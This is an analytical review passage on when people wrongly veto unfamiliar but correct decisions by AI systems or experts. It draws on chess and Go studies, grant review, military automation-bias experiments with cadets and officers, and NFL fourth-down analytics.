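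People overlook a better solution mainly when the familiar one works. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), Sheridan and Reingold gave chess problems to 17 experts and 17 novices. Eight players in each group chose a familiar-looking move when it was good but not the best, but every expert avoided it when it was a blunder. People who follow doctrine are therefore most likely to miss a better plan when the doctrine would work reasonably well, as Loon's straight-line routes did.

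These experiments explain why an expert might not think of a machine's plan, but not why they would reject it once the machine proposed it. The better solution seemed obvious to experts once someone pointed it out. When Bilalić and colleagues showed both wins to 12 other experts, the experts guessed that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one, when the true figure was 18%. One said that no Master would miss it.

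A supervisor may well accept a plan they hadn't thought of if its advantage is that easy to verify, but most plans are harder to judge. A controller can't tell by counting moves whether passing in front is better than passing behind, so they still compare the plan with the familiar solution.

The best chess players were the least affected, and the grandmasters were not affected at all, which also counts against the idea that training simply makes people rigid. The danger seems to lie in knowing the standard method well and the alternatives only slightly.

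### Experts' marks for novel proposals

Scientists who review grant applications have to judge other people's unfamiliar ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to evaluate 150 proposals and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each researcher, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

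The researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords, such as a disease and a technique, that had never appeared together in the published literature. In the 689 scores with enough information about the applicants, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text.

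The fifth of proposals that departed furthest from existing work accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

The penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, it was only about a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance. The researchers argue that the adjustments make the comparison fairer because the proposals being compared are otherwise alike, and adding more adjustments didn't weaken the result. But they couldn't randomly assign novelty to proposals, and they had no record of which ideas would have succeeded. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really have been worse on average, in which case giving them lower marks was good judgment.

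Evaluators also gave lower marks to proposals closer to their own field, by about one point across the full range, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Here the random assignment makes it much more likely that closeness itself caused the difference, so experts can be harsh about familiar work too.

Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the evaluators closest to a proposal's field penalized its novelty most. We would expect that pattern if training in a particular field turned people against new ideas. However, all the evaluators were established medical researchers, so they may have shared broader ideas about what a sound proposal looks like.

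## Experiments and trials with military personnel

Armies teach a shared doctrine more deliberately than most professions do, so officers may be especially likely to reject a good plan because it looks wrong. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that advanced AI will soon present them with such plans. They give an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided to take Vicksburg from the rear by abandoning his supply lines and marching between two enemy forces. Standard practice was to keep supplies secure and hold a safe base. Grant's subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Grant captured Vicksburg.

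Hill and Blair expect the best machine plans to look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. A system that learns by playing against itself isn't limited to what people have already tried, and the more original its plan, the harder its reasoning is to follow. They doubt explanations will help much, because an AI can produce a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it reached the plan. Commanders would have to accept plans they don't understand, or reject them and risk losing to an enemy that trusts its own machines.

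There is little evidence on human override of unfamiliar but correct AI decisions. It comes mostly from games, including AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, and from Grant's Vicksburg campaign, which is famous because it succeeded. A supervisor needs to know how often plans that alarm a good general succeed, and one success can't show that. Sherman, the general alarmed by Grant's plan, also had no veto and had served with Grant long enough to trust him. A commander reviewing an AI's plan can stop it and may have no such experience with the AI.

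### Requiring several AIs to agree

As a remedy, Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AIs. If the AIs agreed, the plan would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate why. The idea comes from the artillery, where a mission proceeds only if independently calculated firing solutions match.

The check works well if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each wrong on 10% of problems, and each problem has one right answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of problems, so at most about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But if half of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as the same outdated map, they make the same mistake on 5% of problems, and between 5% and 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. The commander may also check these answers less carefully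 because both systems gave them.

A correct plan that only one system finds has the opposite problem. Suppose three AIs each have an independent 20% chance of finding an unusual plan that beats the standard one. At least one finds it 49% of the time, but two or more find it only 10% of the time, so when the plan is found, only one AI proposes it in nearly four out of five cases. Hill and Blair wouldn't discard that plan automatically, but they would send it to people who are likely to find it strange and who know that the other systems proposed something else.

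Disagreement about a plan is also weaker evidence that someone is wrong than disagreement about firing data. A campaign may have several good plans, but two gunners who calculate different settings for the same shot can't both be right.

The check is most useful when separately built systems converge on the same strange plan, since unrelated faults would seldom produce it twice. Agreement on a conventional plan is weaker evidence, because systems trained on the same material would probably agree anyway. It would also help if the other AIs looked for flaws in a plan that only one system proposed, instead of only comparing it with their own. Recognizing a good solution can be much easier than finding it, as it was in the chess experiments.

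### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Hill and Blair did not test their claim on officers. The closest experiments with known right answers involve much simpler decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft in partly obscured pictures. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer.

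The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They randomly varied whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the modelled rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no knowledge of AI tend to distrust it, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot are better balanced.

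The switching rate can't establish that, because it combines good changes with bad ones. The advice was right only half the time on a question with two answers, so it carried no information. Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have done best to ignore it, unless a second look showed that the adviser was right. But participants didn't know this, and those who heard that an AI had been tested extensively had some reason to listen.

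Many also had little skill at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. When an AI later advised them, people who had got all five right switched 18% of the time, while those who had got none right switched more than 25% of the time. It makes sense for people who are bad at a task to take more advice.

### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a visual guide.

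| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets resisted bad advice better but were just as reluctant to take good advice. The second conclusion depends on what counts as rejecting advice.

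The paper describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it reports too many trials for that. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easy trials should have included AI advice. Because the advice was correct in a random half of trials, it should have contradicted the cadet in about 262 of the 524, however skilled the cadet was. The paper reports 516. For the public, we should expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice and 780 contradictions, but the paper reports 1,592.

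Kahn and colleagues also modelled the trials with wrong advice separately, and estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are about double the ones in the table, as we would expect if half the trials in the table had correct advice.

The "algorithm aversion" figure therefore appears to include trials in which the AI was right and the participant had already given the same answer. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly, and so never needed to change an answer, would count as averse in about 50% of trials.

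A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. It assumes that the advice was right in exactly half of the cadets' 516 trials and that 77% of their first answers were right, as during practice.

| Cadet's response | AI was right (258 trials) | AI was wrong (258 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Had already given the AI's answer | 199 | 59 |
| Disagreed and kept first answer | 30 | 179 |
| Disagreed and switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 20 |

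On these assumptions, 199 of the 229 supposed rejections were agreements. The cadets rejected correct advice about 30 times, a false veto rate of about 12%. They rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers, but this last figure is very uncertain. It would be about a quarter if their first answers were 85% accurate, and over 60% if they were 70% accurate.

The public got only 52% of practice rounds right. The same calculation suggests that they rejected about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them, or a little over 70% if their accuracy rose to 65% in the main rounds. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. A recount of only the trials in which the advice contradicted the participant would settle this. Until then, the similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% don't show that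 the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion was more common than automation bias in either group.

The difference in automation bias is better supported, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Its cause is less clear. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when people had much more experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognizing aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but willingness to trust an AI might depend on it. The cadets also volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the study didn't randomly assign people to military training.

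The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz also cautions in the article that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was described as human or AI made little difference. Neither description affected how often members of the public switched. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in a supervisor, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

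### When personnel ignore the aid

Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored AI advice altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets filmed scenes through the sight of a simulated remote-controlled gun. A person approached friendly troops, and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

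Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, even though the cadets made many mistakes that accurate labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, they made the correct decision much less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle.

The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have disregarded all of them. If so, they would have avoided being misled by the wrong labels but also lost the benefit of the correct ones. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

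Earlier work for the US Army tested a similar detection aid on students rather than soldiers. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had the students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain. In experiments published in 2003, participants at first expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid. Telling them why it might err restored some of their trust, even when the aid was unreliable. Dietvorst and colleagues later found a similar loss of trust with forecasts.

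### Approving strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion and found that explanations reduced it.

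*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

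Like the experiments by Logg and colleagues, this comparison isolates how people respond to the source of advice, but it doesn't show whether they were right to refuse. A participant who rejects an AI's recommended strike because it might kill many civilians has made a false veto only if the strike was justified. The effect of extra detail suggests that many participants wanted better evidence from the machine and were willing to approve once they had it.

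People may also be more careful in a study than in a war. A commenter on the Schneier on Security page notes that the paper mentions reports of Israeli operators approving a real system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. But the number of targets alone could reduce scrutiny. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 in a day.

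### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of them with decades of service. Each officer read a series of scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Nine features varied randomly across the scenarios, including the AI's purpose, its precision, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it. Officers then rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

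Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when it operated under international regulation. Making a strike system fully autonomous reduced their trust. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko (2024) wrote in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members questioned the merits of partnering with machines. But the average ratings for all three levels of precision were above the midpoint of the scale, so officers seem to have had conditions for partnering with machines more than a general objection to it.

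None of the survey's nine features covered whether the AI's plan resembled what the officer would have done, so the survey can't show how much strategic conformance matters. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour, as it was in Skitka's experiment. An officer who rates AI highly in a survey might still reject an unfamiliar plan.

### Machines that write the plan

A US Air Force experiment in September 2025, called DASH-3, compared the quality of human and machine plans. Personnel from the US, Canada and the UK and AI tools from six companies worked on the same problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action to be "viable", compared with 48% of the humans'. The humans took about 19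 minutes, and the machines were up to 90% faster.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution. The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Participants had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people tended to forget under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted and translated the material for its software. The 97% figure is for the best of six tools, while the 48% figure is for the human plans as a group. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme.

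DASH-3 scored people on the plans they wrote, not on whether they accepted or vetoed the AI's plans, so it did not test overriding. Its results still give plausible values for the override condition. Suppose a commander supervises a tool whose plans are viable 97% of the time, and the staff's replacement for a vetoed plan is viable 48% of the time. Overrides would then reduce the number of unviable plans only if the commander were more than 35 times as likely to veto an unviable plan as a viable one. A commander who vetoed 60% of the unviable plans would have to veto no more than 1.7% of the viable ones.

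That requirement would be much less strict on familiar problems, where the staff's own plans would be better. It would also change if the commander could repair a flawed plan instead of replacing it. A viable plan also won't necessarily win. If the evaluators used doctrine to decide what was tactically valid, they may have marked down the kind of plan Hill and Blair have in mind.

In ordinary staff work, officers may never see an unfamiliar AI plan because they don't ask for one. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes exercises at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a small number of students had access to a language model. The students used it less when working within their own specialty, and those who did use it there often found its answers redundant. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner.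 This pattern may be sensible, since experts gain less from general knowledge, but it also means that the officers best able to judge an unusual idea were the least likely to request one. The evidence comes from surveys and usage records, and the exercises didn't measure whether the experts missed anything useful.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division chose on principle not to use AI to develop courses of action, according to a Modern War Institute article by three of its officers, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie. During the exercise they describe, the staff used AI to extract tasks from orders, draft documents and raise awkward questions about the plan, and produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. But the plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, which the article calls the correct relationship under Army doctrine.

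The staff caught errors in the AI's drafts, including wrong unit names, invented map references and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. An officer can check these against the original order or a map, so catching them is weak evidence of how well the same staff would judge a strange but coherent plan. The rule against machine-written plans keeps bad ones from reaching the commander, along with any good ones. Because no one generates these plans, the brigade cannot measure what it loses by excluding them.

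Work on unmanned vehicles comes closer to a real decision about whether to accept a machine's plan. Cummings, How and colleagues argue for human supervision in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* because automated planners, though fast, may fail when something unexpected happens. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart varied how often the software prompted simulator operators to consider a new schedule. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned on their own timing had a higher workload, and their vehicles performed worse.

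The operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so part of the difference may be due to some operators being better at the task. The software's plans were also new schedules for familiar jobs, and the experiment didn't separate strange schedules from ordinary ones.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether trained commanders would veto a correct but unorthodox plan. Hill and Blair's prediction is plausible, but no military study has measured how often it comes true. The closest measurement is still the MUFASA experiment with air traffic controllers.

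An army could adapt that experiment by showing officers four kinds of plan: good and bad ones that follow doctrine, and good and bad ones that depart from it. Officers would believe that the same AI had produced them all, and each would decide which to stop. If they stopped more of the good plans that depart from doctrine than of the good plans that follow it, that would show that unfamiliarity leads officers to reject good plans. The bad plans, which MUFASA lacked, would show whether the same suspicion also helps officers catch mistakes.

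The hard part of designing these experiments is establishing which unorthodox plans are good. A simulation could test them against an opponent who adapts, but many simulations have doctrine built into their assumptions, so they might undervalue a plan for the same reasons an officer would. Historical campaigns avoid this problem, but each happened only once, so a victory may have been lucky. Officers also study history, and many would probably recognize the Vicksburg campaign even with the map rotated and the names changed.

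## Records of competitive play: Go, chess and American football

The hardest part of testing officers on unorthodox plans is knowing which of them are good. This is much easier in board games. Players record every move, and teachers have long written down what counts as a good one. Programs now play far better than any human, so they can grade the move a player chose against the one they passed over.

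Researchers can also find unfamiliar but correct moves in large numbers. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* compares the best move according to a strong chess engine with the move predicted by a second, human-like engine. Where the two differ, the best move is one that a typical player wouldn't make. But the study was about how long players think, not about overriding AI decisions.

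Records of competitive play show how far experts' habits differ from a strong machine's choices, and how those habits change once experts can study the machine. They don't give a false veto rate, because players in ordinary matches get no machine advice to override.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge.

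Players normally use a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line from the edge. AlphaGo used one against a stone on the fourth line, which put its own stone on the fifth. The conventional objection is that the opponent can extend along the fourth line and secure territory worth more than the attacker's influence over the centre. The European champion Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

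Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone for move 37 on a demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. According to a recollection in a LessWrong thread, *what was so great about move 37*, commentators first called the move a "misclick", then said they didn't understand it, and then said it was known to be bad. Redmond later wrote in American Go E-Journal that it "really took me by surprise". Fan Hui was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the others AlphaGo had played. He had been advising AlphaGo's developers for months and may have been readier than most to look for a reason.

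KataGo, a stronger program that appeared later, provides better evidence that move 37 was good than AlphaGo's win does, because the win also depended on many other moves. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played in the same place.

According to Google, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. This figure is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, so it measures how unusual the move was rather than how good it was. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one Lee won. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond concluded after careful review that move 78 didn't work. It won because AlphaGo responded with a fatal mistake.

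Move 37 was also part of a longer plan. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points out that AlphaGo had already broken convention twice. At move 13 it played elsewhere when professionals would have extended a position at the bottom, and at move 15 it made a threat that they usually save for much later. On Kierulf's reading, move 37 helped the earlier moves work. A supervisor who allowed those two but replaced move 37 with a textbook move might have ended up with a worse position than either a fully conventional plan or AlphaGo's own would have produced. In the override condition, this would mean a low *s*, the chance that a replacement works when the vetoed decision was right.

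Nobody in Seoul could veto AlphaGo's moves. The first reactions suggest that a professional with that power might have used it, but Fan Hui's reaction suggests that a short delay might have prevented the veto. The game is also famous because the strange move succeeded. A supervisor who stopped AlphaGo's fatal mistake in the fourth game would have been right, and researchers have since found ways to provoke such mistakes in strong Go programs. One brilliant move and one blunder can't show whether a supervisor would have improved AlphaGo's results.

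### How professionals' moves changed

Larger collections of games show what professionals did next. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game and scored each move as follows:

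decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. Average quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

Players also departed from previously played sequences earlier in the game. The researchers called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. The table shows the average quality of novel and non-novel moves, adjusted for the player and the move number. Quality is measured in percentage points of winning chance, relative to non-novel moves played before superhuman AI.

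| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. But for most of the period novel moves had been clearly worse on average, so a teacher had good reason to distrust them. After 2016 they were still about 0.1 points worse than other moves, but novelty had almost stopped being a sign of a mistake.

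This kind of novelty is much milder than that of move 37. Almost every game leaves the known sequences by move 21, often through a move that no professional would find odd. The figures therefore can't show how good the really strange moves were.

Shin, Kim and Kim looked more closely at the timing in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). They used the program Leela Zero to grade about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played from January 2014 to March 2020. On average, a move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. The grades had some connection with results, since the average drop was 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers.

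Human play changed little after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. Players improved markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and developers built study tools around such programs. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had played. The new tools also showed the other moves the program had evaluated, its estimate of each side's chance of winning, and the continuation it predicted. A player who disagreed with the program could enter a different move and see how the program would exploit it.

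South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players in the army had little time or computing power to study with the new programs, and their moves didn't significantly improve. After October 2017, the gap between human and machine moves fell by 0.28 points more among players with access than among those in the army. Military service before AlphaGo had no clear effect on the quality of players' moves, so service itself probably doesn't explain the difference.

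Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from seeing the AI's reasoning and not from seeing its actions alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that access to the free programs helped. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of those programs, the estimated benefit was 0.08 points, but the estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with a benefit of 0.28. The programs let players see the AI's calculations, but they also provided far more practice and instant feedback, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

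### Copying moves and learning reasons

Go players did copy some moves from AI programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. In the collection of 5.8 million moves, about 40% matched KataGo's first choice.

To test whether copying explained the whole improvement, Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched the program's. The remaining 60% also got better after 2016. So did the moves players made just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorized sequence should have been less useful. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that stage nearly every game has reached a position new to the players.

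These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a player memorizes the program's best moves and plays them. They don't show that players understood the reasons for the moves. Someone who had memorized the program's second choice would count as having departed from it. Go players also learn standard local sequences, called *joseki*, which can come up at many points in an opening. A player could copy a new corner sequence from a program and use it in a whole-board position that looks unique.

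*Computers and chess masters* reports research by Choi and colleagues in which younger Go professionals improved considerably more than older ones after a free program appeared. Older players may have been more attached to what they had learned, but they may also have used the software less.

Go programs confirmed much of what players already believed about openings. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the world's top player, Ke Jie, declared after losing to a version of AlphaGo that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong". That verdict was too harsh on the opening doctrine. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller upheaval in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to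 its earlier level. Programs that learned without human games mostly arrived at the same families of openings that people used. This analysis covers only two moves, a small part of a game, and would not include move 37.

Beheim also gives an example of how professionals discarded moves before they had engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized the eighth move of a popular opening. Professionals stopped playing the move shortly afterwards, even though it had a respectable win rate. Go Seigen may well have been right, but without a program to test the move, players had to weigh his opinion against a modest set of results, and they followed his opinion.

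### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Nobody controlled what the Go players studied, so the Go records can't be used to separate learning from copying. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) controlled what players studied in a small chess experiment, reported in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

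Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
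|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players are usually right not to trade a queen for less, but a player who rejected this sacrifice for that reason would have been wrong.

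Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. A simple calculation from such uneven changes gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported figure suggests. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that participants may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

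The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments even though they had chosen another. In those cases they had found the unfamiliar move and rejected it, whereas the masters in the Einstellung experiments had failed to see the shorter win. This is the closest example to a false veto in these chess records, but the grandmasters were rejecting their own idea, and they might have changed their minds if they had known that a superhuman program recommended it.

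### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players may consult any engine and overrule it. According to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 online tournament with three ordinary computers. Their opponents included grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited the win to the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to examine positions deeply.

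This suggests that human intervention could strengthen play at the time, but it differed from a commander's veto because the amateurs had several engines to compare. When they rejected one engine's move, they could replace it with another's, which was likely to be good. Under the override condition, replacements this reliable make overriding worthwhile even for a supervisor with only moderate judgment.

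Later results are harder to interpret. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess tournament, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. Those totals don't give a success rate, because they leave out how many games each side played. They also don't account for differences in computing power. A proper comparison would use the same engine on the same hardware, with and without a human.

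The human contribution should have shrunk as engines improved, because the override condition is harder to meet when the machine is more accurate. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. People therefore have little room to add wins, although some may still be preventing losses. These results do not establish the year in which overruling the engine stopped helping, which probably depended on the player and the time available.

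### Fourth down

In American football, the conventional choice has prevailed over statistical advice for decades. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can try to gain the remaining distance, known as "going for it", or kick. A punt gives the ball to the opponent farther down the field, while a field goal attempt can score three points. If the team goes for it and fails, the opponent gets the ball where the attempt ended.

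In an influential 2006 analysis, the economist David Romer used plays from the first quarter, when the score and the clock matter least, to estimate how many points a team could expect from having the ball at each place on the field. Coaches kicked much more often than these estimates justified. Carter and Machol had noted the same discrepancy in 1978.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, tried to explain the coaches' behaviour using National Football League games from 2014 to 2022. They assumed that coaches chose well given some attitude to risk, and worked out which attitude best fitted their decisions. In their model, a cautious coach compares the options by a low quantile, meaning how well each one turns out when things go fairly badly, rather than by the average result. With four yards to gain at one point on the field, punting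 was best for the most cautious coaches, a field goal attempt for those in the middle and going for it for the boldest.

Coaches' choices fitted low quantiles, but coaches became less cautious over the nine seasons and took more risk in the opponent's half than in their own. Because the method assumes that coaches choose well by their own standards, it can't show whether their caution was a mistake. Sandholtz and colleagues cite an estimate by Yam and Lopez that poor fourth-down choices reduce a team's wins by about 0.4 a year. The figure is best read as what one team could gain if it alone changed, since every extra win for one team is a loss for another.

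Some of the coaches' disagreement with the models was justified. The standard records round the distance to a whole number of yards, so a team that needs two inches and one that needs 71 inches can both appear as having one yard to go. The difference is a broken-leg fact, which a coach can see but which is missing from the formula. Sandholtz and colleagues report that this omission made models too aggressive.

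The models also learn from attempts that coaches chose to make. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning the game if its attempt succeeds, 40% if it fails and 48% if it kicks. Going for it is better if the attempt has more than a 40% chance of success. If past attempts succeeded 45% of the time, the model recommends going for it. But if coaches mostly tried when their team looked strong, a typical team in that situation might succeed only 38% of the time, so it should kick. Daly-Grafstein found that this selection can make the recommended policy too bold.

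A model's estimate may be uncertain even when the model has the right information. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) examines a play where the model estimated that going for it would give a chance of winning 1.1 percentage points higher than a field goal attempt would. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled versions of the data, 44% of the refitted models gave the field goal the higher chance of winning, so it would be unfair to say that a coach who kicked there was wrong.

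According to Sandholtz and colleagues, recent work still finds coaches too cautious, but these objections make the size of their error less certain. Not every disagreement was an override, because a coach who kicked in Romer's data usually had no recommendation to reject. The records show differences between doctrine and a model's answers, which we would expect before an override, but they don't show how many overrides occurred.

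### Why Go players changed faster than coaches

Go professionals had clear evidence that AlphaGo was better than they were. By 2017 it had beaten leading players in dozens of online games without a loss. No fourth-down model has a comparable record, because a model can't play a season on its own and football results depend on much more than fourth-down decisions.

The machine's wins made players take it seriously, but their measured improvement came mostly after they could practice with it. A Go player can try a doubtful move at home, see within seconds an estimate of how much it hurts their chances, and repeat this all evening without losing a real game. A football coach can't replay a fourth down to test the other choice. If going for it raises the chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points in evenly matched games, reliably detecting the benefit from wins and losses alone would take about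 32,000 games with each choice, and a team plays only 17 regular-season games a year.

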